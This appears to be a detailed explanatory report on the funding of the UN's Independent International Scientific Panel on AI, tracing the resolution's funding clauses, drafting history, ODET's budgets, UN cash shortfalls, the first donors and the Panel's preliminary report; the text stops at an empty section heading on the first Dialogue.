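# How the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is funded

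## The Panel and the two paragraphs that fund it

The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence (the Panel) is a body of 40 experts that reviews research on AI for UN member states. The UN General Assembly created it on 26 August 2025 by adopting resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue), a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civic groups. States had already agreed to both in principle in September 2024, in the Global Digital Compact, an annex to a broader agreement, the Pact for the Future. Neither deals with military uses of AI.

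Panel members serve for three years in a personal capacity and do no original research. Each year they must give the UN one summary report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and they may add shorter thematic briefs. They present the report at the Dialogue, and their two co-chairs answer questions from the General Assembly up to twice a year. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, the Assembly appointed the first 40 members in February 2026 for terms that end on 11 February 2029, by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The Dialogue lasts at most two days and takes place alongside an existing UN meeting, in Geneva in 2026 and in New York in 2027. The Dialogue's co-chairs write a summary afterwards.

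All this takes staff, meeting rooms, editing and plane tickets. The Assembly dealt with the cost in two of the resolution's twelve paragraphs. In paragraph 10 it asked the Secretary-General to support both bodies from the UN's existing resources, and in paragraph 11 it encouraged governments, companies and foundations to contribute.

### How a new UN task gets its money

The UN has two main sources of income. Assessed contributions are dues that every member state must pay, set by a fixed scale, and they fund the programme budget, the UN's regular yearly budget. That budget was about $3.45 billion for 2026, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on UN negotiations. A state that falls two full years behind on its dues loses its vote in the General Assembly under Article 19 of the UN Charter. Voluntary contributions come from governments, companies and foundations, which decide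 whether to give and how much, and may earmark a gift for a use they choose. The UN often holds these gifts in a trust fund, an account for a stated purpose, and calls the money "extrabudgetary". Donors can also give in kind, by lending staff or premises.

States are normally told what a new UN activity will cost before they vote on it. Rule 153 of the General Assembly's rules of procedure, reproduced on the United Nations' *Administrative and Budgetary Committee (Fifth Committee)* page, bars committees from recommending a resolution that costs money without an estimate from the Secretary-General. The Assembly also may not vote on a resolution that the Secretary-General expects to cost money until the Fifth Committee, where all member states negotiate the budget, has had a chance to state how the resolution would affect the budget.

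In October 2025, UN budget officials explained the remaining steps to delegates in the United Nations' *The link between mandate creation and the Budget process* (2025). If a draft resolution would give the Secretariat (the UN's own staff) new or larger tasks, the Secretary-General prepares a statement of programme budget implications, which serves as a supplementary budget request. States receive it before they adopt the draft. The Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions (ACABQ), a body of experts, examines the request first, then the Fifth Committee does. The Assembly then approves the money by a formal decision alongside the resolution. States can cut the request during this process. For the first work on the Pact for the Future, the Secretary-General asked for $8.5 million for 2025 and the Fifth Committee approved $2.9 million, IISD reported.

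Small differences in wording determine whether a draft starts this process. In the officials' examples, a "request" for a new report has budget implications, but an invitation to write the same report does not, and neither does a decision to maintain something. A draft seems to have budget implications only if it instructs the Secretariat, rather than invites it, to do something new. Even then, the Secretariat proposes extra resources only if an internal review finds that existing staff and money cannot cover the work.

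Paragraph 10 brings no new dues-funded money, although it appears to meet both conditions. The Assembly makes a request in it, and in August 2025 the UN had no such panel to support. But by requesting support "within existing resources and mandates", states told the Secretary-General to absorb the work, which settled in advance the question that the internal review exists to answer. The Secretary-General must therefore either take staff time from other tasks or find a donor. The work still costs money, but no committee has to agree on a figure. The Assembly passes a new budget every year and could still vote money for the Panel later, but somebody would have to propose it and win the argument in the Fifth Committee.

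The formula "within existing resources" also appears outside AI. *PBI process* (2023), a briefing by United Nations budget officials, includes an earlier case. In 2022, the sponsors of a draft before the UN's Economic and Social Council asked the Secretary-General for options to strengthen a committee of experts on geographic data "within existing resources", including through a dedicated secretariat. They wanted the options to come with the next budget proposal. Resolution 79/325 contains no request for a dedicated secretariat or for options to accompany the next budget proposal.

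### Who must do what under paragraphs 10 and 11

Paragraph 10 addresses only the Secretary-General, whom the Assembly asks to "facilitate" "appropriate Secretariat support". Facilitating support is less than providing it, and the Assembly did not specify the number of posts, the services or a test of what would be appropriate. The Panel and the Dialogue also share whatever support there is, though the Panel needs people who can help scientists draft and review a report and the Dialogue needs people who can run a two-day conference. Like the money clause, the addition of "and mandates" to "existing resources" limits the support, because the work has to fit under instructions that UN offices already have.

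For this help, the Secretary-General is to draw on "United Nations system-wide capacities", including those of the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI. The UN system includes not only the Secretariat but also specialised agencies with their own budgets and governing bodies. The working group was set up in October 2020 to exchange information and coordinate work on AI, and has more than 50 UN bodies as members, according to the ITU's *UN Inter-Agency Working Group on AI*. So its "capacities" are mostly the staff and expertise that its members agree to lend. Paragraph 10 puts no obligation on those members. In paragraph 9, the Assembly encourages the agencies to take the Panel's work into account, but only within their own "mandates and resources".

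In paragraph 11, the Assembly "encourages" but does not require contributions from states, companies, banks and other financial bodies, foundations, and any other donor "in a position to do so". That includes almost anyone with money, including AI companies. The stated purpose, "the effective functioning of the Panel and Dialogue", is also broad. A donor could pay for the staff who help prepare the Panel's report or for a conference hall.

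Travel support for "representatives and stakeholders" of developing countries is the only use mentioned specifically. Without it, governments, civic groups and researchers from poorer countries might have no one at a meeting in Geneva or New York. Read strictly, "representatives and stakeholders" fits people who attend the Dialogue better than it fits the Panel's members, who represent no country. A Panel member's travel would come under the general purpose instead.

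Finally, the contributions are to be ones "that are made public in the interest of full transparency". This is the only condition that the Assembly attached to gifts. The Assembly did not specify who must publish the information, where, or how soon after a gift arrives, or whether the public should see only the donor's name or also the amount and any terms the donor set. Because the condition is part of an encouragement, strictly speaking, it describes the kind of gift that the Assembly hopes for and does not order any official to keep a register. A donor or an official could probably reveal little and still comply with the wording.

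The rule for the experts is much firmer. In paragraph 2 the Assembly "requires" candidates to disclose any financial, professional or personal conflict of interest when they are nominated and throughout their service. Donors have no comparable duty. Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) mentioned the resolution's commitment to avoiding conflicts of interest alongside worries about money from technology firms, but that commitment covers the Panel's members, not its donors.

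### How the wording changed in 2025

Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations as co-facilitators, drafting the text and looking for compromises. Between February and August 2025 they issued an elements paper, a "zero draft" and a series of revisions. Over those months a planned secretariat was reduced to a request for support, but the invitation to donors remained from the zero draft onwards.

| Text (2025) | Support for the two bodies | Voluntary contributions | Later review |
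|---|---|---|---|
| Elements paper, 28 February | A secretariat "located within the UN" | No mention | Possible |
| Zero draft, 19 March | A Secretariat drawing on three named UN bodies | Encouraged | Compulsory |
| Second revision, 4 June | Support "within existing resources and mandate"; no UN body named | Encouraged, with travel support | Compulsory |
| Third revision, 24 June | As before, plus the Inter-Agency Working Group | Encouraged, and "made public" | Optional |
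| Fourth revision, 17 July | Unchanged | Unchanged | Optional |
| Resolution, 26 August | "Mandate" becomes "mandates" | Unchanged | Optional |

The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) summarizes the co-facilitators' two rounds of talks with member states and one with outside groups. It includes plans for a secretariat for each body, in coordination with UN agencies, but does not discuss who would pay. The co-facilitators also expected the Panel to publish in all six official UN languages.

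The zero draft went further. It would have had the Assembly ask the Secretary-General "to operationalize a Secretariat" by drawing on capacities across the UN system, and it named three bodies: the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET), which is part of the UN Secretariat; the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications; and UNESCO, the agency for education, science and culture. The words "existing resources" did not appear, but the next paragraph already encouraged states, companies, financial institutions and foundations to give. Voluntary funding was therefore planned at least eleven weeks before the limit on the UN's own spending entered the text, so the donor clause cannot have originally been written to make up for that limit. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC 2025), a business group, reviewed this draft paragraph by paragraph.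 It asked for more private-sector expertise on the Panel and welcomed the disclosure of interests, but did not comment on the secretariat or the contributions.

The first revision, dated 15 May, would have been expensive to run. According to *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* by CADE, a civil-society project that followed the talks, it proposed a 40-member Panel, a 20-member committee to choose the experts, and a "Plenary on AI". The Plenary would be a new body under the Assembly and meet twice a year. Delegates held three readings of the revision, the last on 28 May, according to the calendar in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*.

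One week later the design was much leaner. The plenary, the selection committee and the names of ODET, ITU and UNESCO had been removed, according to CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. The second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* instead contained a request to "facilitate" support "within existing resources and mandate". It also dropped the promise of publication in six languages. The structure and the funding were cut together, which looks like a single bargain, though the cuts may simply reflect the UN's finances, since the organisation had ended 2024 with $760 million in unpaid dues. The covering letter (United Nations, 2025) doesn't settle the question, because the co-facilitators wrote only that they had worked from member states' edits and from "bridging proposals" on points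 of disagreement, and they attributed no clause to any country.

Delegates then made two additions within three weeks. The third revision, dated 24 June, added the Inter-Agency Working Group as a source of support and required that contributions be "made public". In the same draft, the co-facilitators changed the rule on experts' conflicts of interest from one that "encourages" disclosure to one that "requires" it. Someone in the negotiations evidently wanted more protection against outside influence, and the draft provided it, though its terms are stronger for experts than for donors.

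The funding clauses hardly changed after that. The United Nations' fourth revision repeated them word for word. On 17 July the co-facilitators, Chan Valverde (2025) of Costa Rica and her Spanish counterpart, sent a letter putting that draft under a silence procedure, which meant it would count as agreed unless a state objected by 1 p.m. the next day. A fifth revision still followed on 1 August, and the Assembly's president sent it to member states in the United Nations' *Letter from the President of the General Assembly* (2025). The last big dispute was over whether the Dialogue should lead to a negotiated declaration on AI governance. States settled on milder "common understandings", which CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel* describes as the most significant change from the fourth revision.

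### Why the text names no secretariat

Tony Oweke gives the fullest explanation for the missing names. He represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the UN's AI negotiations before he joined the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. In *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he writes that member states were unwilling to place the secretariat in ODET and turned instead to the wider expertise of the UN bodies in the Inter-Agency Working Group.

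Governments wanted to confine the UN to administrative and logistical help and to keep it away from the Panel's methods and the content of its reports, partly because of how UN bodies compete for money. Oweke argues that bodies with overlapping mandates on AI compete for shrinking donor contributions, which leads them to fight over mandates, lobby governments for favourable wording and give self-serving advice about rules and procedure. Governments disagreed, however, about whether they should have some say over the Panel's administration and governance. Developing countries wanted this, and richer countries fought it.

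The drafts are consistent with this account. ODET's name was gone by 4 June and the working group's had appeared by 24 June, as expected if states first rejected ODET and then looked for a substitute. But ITU and UNESCO were removed along with ODET, so the drafts alone cannot show that states objected to ODET in particular. The only source for that is Oweke, who took part in the talks and wrote about them some months later. Other delegations may remember the talks differently.

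Whatever states intended, their final wording does not exclude ODET. It leaves the choice to the Secretary-General, who may draw on "system-wide capacities", and ODET is one of these. Within a month of the adoption, Chatham House described ODET as the secretariat and said it would "apparently depend on voluntary, direct funding", including from technology firms. ODET now coordinates the UN staff who serve the Panel.

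Oweke also reports broad agreement that the Panel needed protection from big technology companies. Paragraph 11 seems at odds with this, since both the zero draft and the final resolution invite the private sector to donate. The only safeguard states added between the two versions was public disclosure. They may have thought disclosure was enough, or they may have doubted that governments alone would pay.

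### Adoption, omissions and the 2027 review

The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, and the published statements from that day contain nothing about money. Iraq spoke for the Group of 77 and China, the bloc for which Oweke had worked. The Group of 77 (2025) thanked Kenya for eight months of negotiation on its behalf and listed its priorities as capacity-building, a role in nominations, a clear outcome for the Dialogue and continuity for both bodies. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, stressed the Panel's scientific independence, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Neither speaker connected independence or continuity with a budget. Consensus statements are polite by convention, so this is weak evidence that anyone was content with the arrangement, but it suggests that no large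 bloc chose to contest the funding.

The two paragraphs leave much unregulated. The Assembly named no trust fund to receive the gifts. It set no minimum income below which the Panel could not do its work, and no limit on what a single donor may give. It did not forbid donors from earmarking gifts for one activity or bar any class of donor, so a company whose products the Panel assesses may pay for the staff who support the Panel. It also made no provision for a shortfall. General UN rules on gifts may fill some of these gaps.

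Under paragraph 12, the Assembly "may" consider and decide on the continuation of the two bodies' terms of reference during its high-level review of the Global Digital Compact, in the session that opens in September 2027. Drafts before the third revision required it to do so. The change helps the Panel because its survival no longer depends on a mandatory review, but it also means that no one has to reopen the question of funding. If the Assembly does reopen it then, the first Panel members will be a little over halfway through their terms.

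Until then, much depends on the word "appropriate", because either two part-time officials or an office of twenty would satisfy paragraph 10. After eight months of drafting, the text specifies whom the Secretary-General may ask for help but not how much help to provide. That amount depends on the posts already in the UN's budget and on what donors choose to give.

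## What the UN's own budget pays for

ODET, the office that coordinates the Panel's UN staff, has had dues-funded posts only since January 2025. Before that it was the office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology and depended on voluntary contributions. It received $5.27 million of these between January 2021 and November 2024, or about $1.35 million a year, according to the ACABQ report in the United Nations' *Revised estimates resulting from General Assembly resolution 79/1* (2024). The European Union and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American philanthropy, gave more than 60 per cent of this. Japan, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the Gates Foundation gave smaller sums, and no company is listed as a donor.

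### The 2024 request for staff

The Secretary-General proposed ODET in late 2024, as part of his $8.5 million request for the first work on the Pact for the Future. He wanted to move six of the Envoy's posts from voluntary funding to the programme budget and to add ten new ones. The new posts included a director, two policy researchers and a reporting officer, who could have done much of what a scientific panel needs from its secretariat. He estimated that ODET would cost $2.7 million in 2025 and $3.4 million in 2026.

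ACABQ supported the six transfers but none of the new posts. It wanted a fuller explanation of what ODET's policy and research section would do, and a map of the UN's other coordinating bodies so that the new office would not duplicate them. It recommended that the Secretary-General reassess the office's needs and present them in the next budget.

The 23 proposed posts, of which ACABQ recommended seven, do not include ODET's ten. According to the United Nations' *Fifth Committee Delegates Support Proposed Funding to Implement Pact for Future*, the Secretary-General asked for 33 new posts in all: 22 for the political affairs department, ten for ODET and one for operational support. The seven recommended posts were all in political affairs, for work such as mediation and conflict prevention.

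The Fifth Committee followed this advice on 24 December 2024. It approved the creation of ODET, the six transfers and $1,543,000, or 57 per cent of what the Secretary-General had requested for the office, according to its report in the United Nations' *Proposed programme budget for 2025* (2024). The $2.9 million that IISD reported covers only the Pact's main text. The Committee approved another $1.7 million for the Global Digital Compact, including ODET's share, so the Secretary-General received about $4.6 million of the $8.5 million he had requested.

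The six transfers covered everyone then working in the Envoy's office except three junior professional officers, whose governments usually sponsor them. Two mid-level positions were vacant. Dues therefore replaced gifts in funding the office's core staff, but did not add to their number. ODET still planned to raise voluntary money to supplement its work.

In the Fifth Committee's debate, the British delegate was disappointed by the reductions ACABQ had recommended. The American delegate called the Pact and its annexes "very significant agreements" but regretted that the request had arrived so late in the session, the United Nations reported.

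The Secretary-General listed paragraph 56 of the Compact, in which states agreed to create the Panel and the Dialogue, among the paragraphs that required additional resources. But ACABQ's breakdown of the request has no separate amount for that paragraph, probably because states had not yet negotiated what either body would do.

By contrast, the Fifth Committee approved separate funding of $176,900 for the Compact's working group on data governance in 2025. This matches the amount requested for meeting costs and 48 trips by representatives of developing countries. States thus used dues to fund the kind of travel that they left to donors for the Panel and the Dialogue.

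Paragraph 10 directs the Secretary-General to the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI for help. ITU and UNESCO provide the group's secretariat with extrabudgetary money, according to the United Nations, as cited in ACABQ's report. Some of the "existing resources" available to the Panel therefore came from voluntary contributions.

### ODET's budget for 2026

In his first proposal for 2026, the Secretary-General asked for three more ODET posts. He then revised the whole UN budget downwards under UN80, a cost-cutting and reform programme he had launched in March 2025. The United Nations' *Revised estimates relating to the proposed programme budget for 2026* (2025) is dated 4 September 2025, nine days after the Assembly created the Panel, but its ODET entry does not mention the Panel. The review behind the revision had started in May, so officials may have settled the office's figures before the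 Panel existed.

| ODET, dues-funded | 2025, approved | 2026, first proposal | 2026, after UN80 cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| Total | $1,623,200 | $1,898,500 | $1,611,800 |
| Staff travel | $133,100 | $133,100 | $38,100 |
| Consultants | $105,900 | $40,200 | $0 |

ODET fared better than the rest of the UN. According to IISD, the General Assembly approved a 2026 budget that largely followed the Secretary-General's proposal to cut money by 15 per cent and posts by almost 19 per cent. His revised figure for ODET, $1.6 million, was only 0.7 per cent below its 2025 budget, and he proposed two more posts. The revised proposal included nothing for another office planned under the Pact, for a Special Envoy for Future Generations. But ODET's $1.6 million was less than half of the $3.4 million he had expected it to need in 2026 before the Panel's terms of reference existed.

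The cuts also took 71 per cent of ODET's proposed travel money, all its consultants and its only administrative assistant. The Secretary-General planned to hold more meetings online and divide the administrative work among the remaining staff. This is workable for a small policy office, but harder for one that also has to organise the work of 40 experts around the world.

States then removed another post, a new junior programme officer for ODET, without giving a reason. The decision is in the United Nations' *Questions relating to the proposed programme budget for 2026* (2025), the draft resolution that came out of the Fifth Committee's negotiations in December. That leaves at most seven dues-funded posts for 2026, including the head of the office. The people in these posts also advise the UN's leadership on technology, deal with governments and companies, coordinate digital work across the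 UN and follow up the Global Digital Compact.

Three other parts of the December text affect the Panel's prospects, although none refers to it:

- States asked the Secretary-General to absorb the cost of new tasks within existing resources "where appropriate". Paragraph 10 of the Panel's resolution is thus an early case of what has become a general instruction.
- They urged him to provide timely information about the cost of draft resolutions before the Assembly adopts them.
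- They decided to stop adjusting the budget for inflation and exchange rates from 2027, pending a review. If ODET's budget stays level in dollars, it will buy a little less each year.

### What a costed panel looks like

States created another scientific panel in the same Assembly session as the AI Panel, and for that one they did ask what it would cost. The Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War has 21 members, who serve in a personal capacity. Its task is to examine what a nuclear war would do to the climate, public health, agriculture and economies, and to publish a report for the Assembly to consider in 2027. The Assembly's disarmament committee approved the draft resolution on 1 November 2024 by 144 votes to 3, with 30 abstentions.

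The United Nations' *Nuclear war effects and scientific research* (2024) is the Secretary-General's statement of the resolution's programme budget implications. It gives separate costs for ten days of consultations in each of two years, webcasts of 20 meetings each year, and two documents of 15,000 and 40,000 words in the six official languages.

| Cost of the nuclear war panel | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
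|---|---|---|---|
| Documents in six languages | $0 | $43,200 | $115,100 |
| Videoconferencing | $46,000 | $46,000 | $0 |
| Travel for the chair | $9,500 | $9,500 | $0 |
| Webcasting | $5,900 | $5,900 | $0 |
| Staff assessment (an internal tax on UN salaries) | $0 | $5,200 | $13,800 |
| Total | $61,400 | $109,800 | $128,900 |

The three-year total is only about $300,000 because the list leaves out salaries for a secretariat, travel for the other 20 members and new studies, which the draft resolution allows the panel to commission. A formal estimate covers what the Secretariat thinks the draft resolution requires, which may be much less than the scientists would like.

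According to the statement, the UN could not absorb the cost in 2025 because the Secretary-General could not identify any activity to end, postpone or reduce. The panel therefore needed an additional $61,400.

States gave it no new money for that year. In a report with the same title as the estimate, the United Nations' *Nuclear war effects and scientific research* (2024), the Fifth Committee wanted "every effort" made to absorb the $61,400. If that failed, the Secretary-General was to report the extra spending in his account of the 2025 budget.

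The nuclear panel went through the full procedure and received much the same instruction as the AI Panel. But the process gave it two advantages that the AI Panel lacks: states know what they asked the Secretariat to absorb, and they have accepted that it may have to spend more than planned.

The Fifth Committee treated other new tasks more favorably on the same day. According to the United Nations' *Programme budget implications relating to the programme budget for 2025* (2024), it approved $143,800 for a resolution on military AI, the subject that the Panel is not allowed to cover. The money came from the contingency fund, a reserve for new tasks. The Committee also approved $5.2 million for talks on international tax cooperation and 15 new posts for the UN convention on cybercrime. States were therefore willing to spend dues on new work, including work on AI, even when the UN was short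 of money.

A similar estimate for the AI Panel would have to settle how many staff it needs, how often its members meet in person and whether its reports appear in all six languages. The UN's own prices give a rough idea of the amounts involved:

- **Staff:** one mid-level officer in Geneva cost about $220,000 a year in the 2024 request for the data governance group.
- **Travel:** the same group's 48 trips cost about $3,270 each. At that price, one meeting of all 40 Panel members would cost about $131,000.
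- **Translation:** the nuclear panel's documents cost about $2.88 a word in six languages. A 40,000-word report would therefore cost $115,000.

The AI Panel would cost almost $690,000 a year with two officers, one meeting and one such report. This minimal version excludes the Dialogue, thematic briefs and outside experts, but would still take more than two-fifths of ODET's 2025 budget. Meeting online or publishing only in English would reduce the cost.

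The Pact also contained a closer model, a high-level expert group that states created to recommend measures of development that go beyond gross domestic product. ACABQ accepted an executive secretary and a programme officer for it, for nine months each, and $133,100 for 15 members to attend two sessions. The Fifth Committee endorsed ACABQ's recommendations. A small, paid secretariat for an expert group was therefore an ordinary request, which states had granted eight months before they adopted the Panel's resolution.

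### Approved budgets and cash in hand

An approved budget authorizes the Secretary-General to spend, but the cash arrives only when states pay their dues. Many pay late, and some do not pay in full. The Secretary-General described the results in the introduction to the United Nations' *Proposed programme budget for 2026* (2025). The UN began 2024 with $859 million in unpaid dues and a cash deficit of $405 million. It restricted spending from January, borrowed from its reserves and from the accounts of closed war crimes tribunals, and almost ran out of cash in December. States paid $490 million of that year's dues that month, too late for most of the work the money was meant to support.

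The UN began 2025 with another deficit, of $135 million. By March officials were trying to hold back about $600 million, or 17 per cent of the budget, to avoid defaulting on payments. They restricted spending and hiring. If every office had been cut by 17 per cent, ODET would have lost about $276,000, more than the yearly cost of a mid-level officer. In practice the cuts affected offices differently, because an office with a vacancy can save money by leaving it open, while a fully staffed one has to cut elsewhere. The 2026 budget already assumes that about one professional post in ten will be vacant.

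A rule about unspent money made the shortage worse. When the UN spends less than its approved budget, it must credit the difference to member states against a later year's dues, even if it never received the money. For example, if the Assembly approves $100 but states pay only $80 and the UN spends all of it, the UN still owes them a $20 credit. It then bills them $20 less for the later year, which leaves it with less cash for that year's work.

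The credits due against the 2026 assessments came to $299 million, almost 9 per cent of the budget later approved. In May 2025 the Secretary-General asked to suspend their return temporarily. The question was still open in February 2026, when Australia spoke for itself, Canada and New Zealand in the Fifth Committee. According to UN Transcripts' *Fifth Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2026), the three countries criticised the obligation to return money "never received in the first place". They expected the Secretariat to present options for calculating credits from the UN's actual income. If credits were calculated that way, the UN would owe nothing in the example above, because it spent all the money it received.

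Such a change would help the UN use its existing budget but would not add a post for the Panel. The three countries also called for restraint in creating new tasks and for adequate resources for those that states approve. They did not mention the Panel, although it is the kind of new task they were concerned about.

Donations are partly protected from these problems because they arrive separately from states' dues. An official paid from a trust fund can start work even while a hiring freeze keeps a dues-funded post empty. The cash shortage therefore makes a donation more valuable to the Panel than the same amount budgeted from dues, and makes the Panel more dependent on donors.

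The budget tables list ODET's staff by grade, not by task, so they don't show how much time anyone spends on the Panel. The dues-funded figures also exclude gifts and any staff lent by agencies such as ITU and UNESCO. If all seven dues-funded posts were filled and their holders worked only on the Panel, there would be at most about one dues-funded ODET official for every six Panel members.

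## Who gave in the first year and what the Panel produced

Four donors, none of them a company, helped cover what the UN's own budget did not. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. On the report's last page, the Panel Secretariat thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a charity in the American philanthropic group founded by eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar.

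The Panel Secretariat writes that the Panel could not have carried out its responsibilities without the donors' "financial and in-kind contributions". Even allowing for the usual generosity of acknowledgements, this amounts to an official admission that existing resources were not enough. The acknowledgement gives no amounts, dates or conditions and does not separate money from help in kind, so it does not show whether Germany, for example, gave more than Japan.

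Spain's help is the easiest to trace. It offered to host the Panel's first in-person meeting when the General Assembly appointed the members, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Spanish Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez opened that meeting in Madrid on 22 April and thanked the Speaker of Congress for the use of a room in the lower house of parliament (Sánchez, 2026, *Remarks by the President of the Government, Pedro Sánchez*). It is unclear whether Spain also paid for flights and hotels, which would have cost far more than the room. By the earlier estimate, they would have cost about $131,000 for all 40 members.

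### The trust fund

When the Assembly created the Panel, ODET already had an account for gifts, the Digital Cooperation Fund, which the UN launched in 2023 to pay for digital projects that several UN bodies run together. The fund's annual report for 2025, *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026), cites resolution 79/325 and "seeks investments" for the Panel. Twelve donors had committed $8.6 million to the fund by March 2026. That total covers all the fund's work since 2023, including open-source software and public digital systems such as those for identity and payments.

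ODET has the leading role in deciding how to spend the money. Under the terms of reference of the Digital Cooperation Fund (2025), it chairs a steering committee that also includes the UN University and the UN Development Programme. The committee tries to reach consensus, and if it fails, the chair decides. The committee divides un-earmarked gifts among the fund's themes, one of which is AI governance. A separate UN office holds the money and charges 1 per cent.

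Only two of the Panel's four donors are among the fund's twelve. Japan and Spain are absent, so they gave either after March 2026 or by another route. Germany is on the list, but its money is too old to have been meant for the Panel. The UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Financial Reporting on Sources and Uses of Funds* (2025) lists German payments of $438,596 in 2023 and $314,490 in 2024, and the 2026 edition lists no more. The help for which the Panel Secretariat thanks Germany must therefore have come later, in kind or outside the fund, unless ODET used money left over from before the Panel existed.

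There is more reason to think that Omidyar Network gave money for the Panel. In its previous annual report, the Digital Cooperation Fund (2025) recorded $350,000 from Omidyar Network. The total is now $750,000, and the second gift appears to date from September 2025, the month after the Assembly created the Panel. The additional $400,000 would cover more than half of the $690,000 that a minimal panel might cost in a year. However, the fund does not say what the gift was for.

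In July 2026, the UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *UNODET* page showed $4.39 million in total allocations to ODET, up from $2.41 million in March. ODET could therefore have received at most about $2 million for the Panel through the fund during those months. Much of the increase may have gone to other projects, since ODET also runs the fund's work on public digital systems with the UN Development Programme.

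Voluntary money supported work toward the Panel before it existed. One of the Digital Cooperation Fund's projects kept scientists and policymakers engaged while states negotiated the resolution, and the fund says the project contributed to the resolution's adoption.

### The Panel Secretariat

The preliminary report names 21 people in the Panel Secretariat:

| Task | People | UN body |
|---|---|---|
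| Coordinator | 1 | ODET (its head, Amandeep Singh Gill) |
| Coordination and support | 3 | ODET |
| Fundraising and logistics | 2 | ODET |
| Communications | 3 | ODET |
| Editing and drafting | 3 | UN University |
| Rapporteurs | 9 | UNESCO (3), ITU (2), human rights office (2), Industrial Development Organization (1), Department of Peace Operations (1) |

This roughly matches paragraph 10. Twelve of the 21 people work for bodies other than ODET, so the Secretary-General did draw on "system-wide capacities". But 14 of the 21 come from ODET, ITU and UNESCO, the three bodies that states had removed from the zero draft. The United Nations' *FAQ* names the same three in its description of the Panel Secretariat and refers to the rest only as "other system-wide capacities".

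Nine of the people listed work for ODET, which had at most seven dues-funded posts for 2026, so at least two of them must have been paid in some other way, such as from gifts or by a government that lent them. The list does not show how much time anyone spent on the Panel. Gill also runs ODET and chairs the fund's steering committee, and one of the two fundraisers is a contact for the fund.

The rapporteurs' time was also a kind of contribution, although their employers are not on the donor list. If each of the nine gave a quarter of their time for four months, their work was worth about $165,000 at the UN's rate for a mid-level officer in Geneva. Three departments of the UN Secretariat, responsible for conferences, communications and maps, also helped. "Existing resources" therefore paid for part of the first report, but nobody has published what share.

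The three editors answer to the Panel on the content and language of what they write, and to the UN University on administrative matters. They must also follow the Panel Secretariat's timelines and share their drafts with it. The Panel says this arrangement is meant to protect its scientific independence. The UN describes the Secretariat's role as "enabling" and says the Panel's findings need no UN approval.

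### Four months of work

The Panel first met on 3 March 2026 and elected as co-chairs Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. It had 120 days until publication. Members split into seven working groups on subjects such as the economy, security and human rights, and held more than 60 virtual meetings. Bengio told the General Assembly on 19 June that most members attended two or three a week (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026).

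The Panel's members met in person only once, for three days in Madrid, seven weeks after the first meeting. There they discussed the report's structure and scope and formed a small editorial group with at least one volunteer from each working group. They also agreed that a member who rejected a conclusion could have the disagreement stated at the end of the report, but no member did so.

The Panel produced a 58-page report with 386 references. The report summarises evidence in the seven areas and lists questions the Panel cannot yet answer with confidence, including whether AI will raise productivity across whole economies and whether rules on AI work in practice. The Panel left wider consultation with outside experts for later. Its *Preliminary Report* page offers the executive summary in all six official UN languages but the full text only in English and French.

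The Panel plans to present its next annual report, which the United Nations (2026) calls the "first comprehensive report", at the second Dialogue in New York in May 2027. Before then, it intends to publish thematic briefs, whose possible subjects include child safety and the environment.

### Why the first report was preliminary

The UN originally announced a larger first milestone for the Panel, which its *FAQ* describes as an "inaugural annual report" at the July Dialogue. By June, Bengio was telling states that the first annual report would come in 2027.

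He said that because members were appointed in February and the report was due in early July, it was clear from the beginning that the report could not be comprehensive. At the launch, Ressa said that the members had written it in about a month and a half, according to UN Transcripts. Much of the delay came before the Panel had any members. The UN took applications until the end of October 2025 and received more than 2,600. More than half of the time between the resolution and the first Dialogue had passed before the Assembly appointed the members.

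The timetable alone could explain the result. Oweke notes that the UN's climate panel takes six to seven years to produce each assessment, and its biodiversity counterpart takes about three. Forty people who had never worked together would have struggled to produce a full assessment in four months, whatever their budget.

There is weaker evidence that resources also mattered. Bengio called the Madrid meeting "crucial" and said more such meetings would be vital. He then asked states for money: "It's necessary to continue funding such initiatives, please". None of the delegations that spoke afterwards offered any or commented on the request, and Germany, Japan and Spain did not speak. An earlier in-person meeting might have saved some weeks, and more editors might have allowed an outside review. The translations also seem to have been omitted to save money, though the reason may again have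 been a lack of time.

Neither co-chair said that a lack of money had made the report shorter or later. The Panel has no published work plan or budget, so there is no way to compare what it did with what it would have done with more money. The 2027 report will be a better test of whether funding limits the Panel's work, because the Panel will have had about ten months since the first report. If the 2027 report is also thin, the timetable will be a less convincing explanation.

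The UN's cash position may be somewhat better by then. On 30 June 2026, the day before the launch, the Assembly agreed to a trial in which the UN returns unspent money to states only if it has received that money. Secretary-General António Guterres, who had sought the change for almost a decade, announced it at the same press briefing as the report. The trial settles, for now, the question that was still open in February and makes hiring freezes less likely.

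### The first Dialogue

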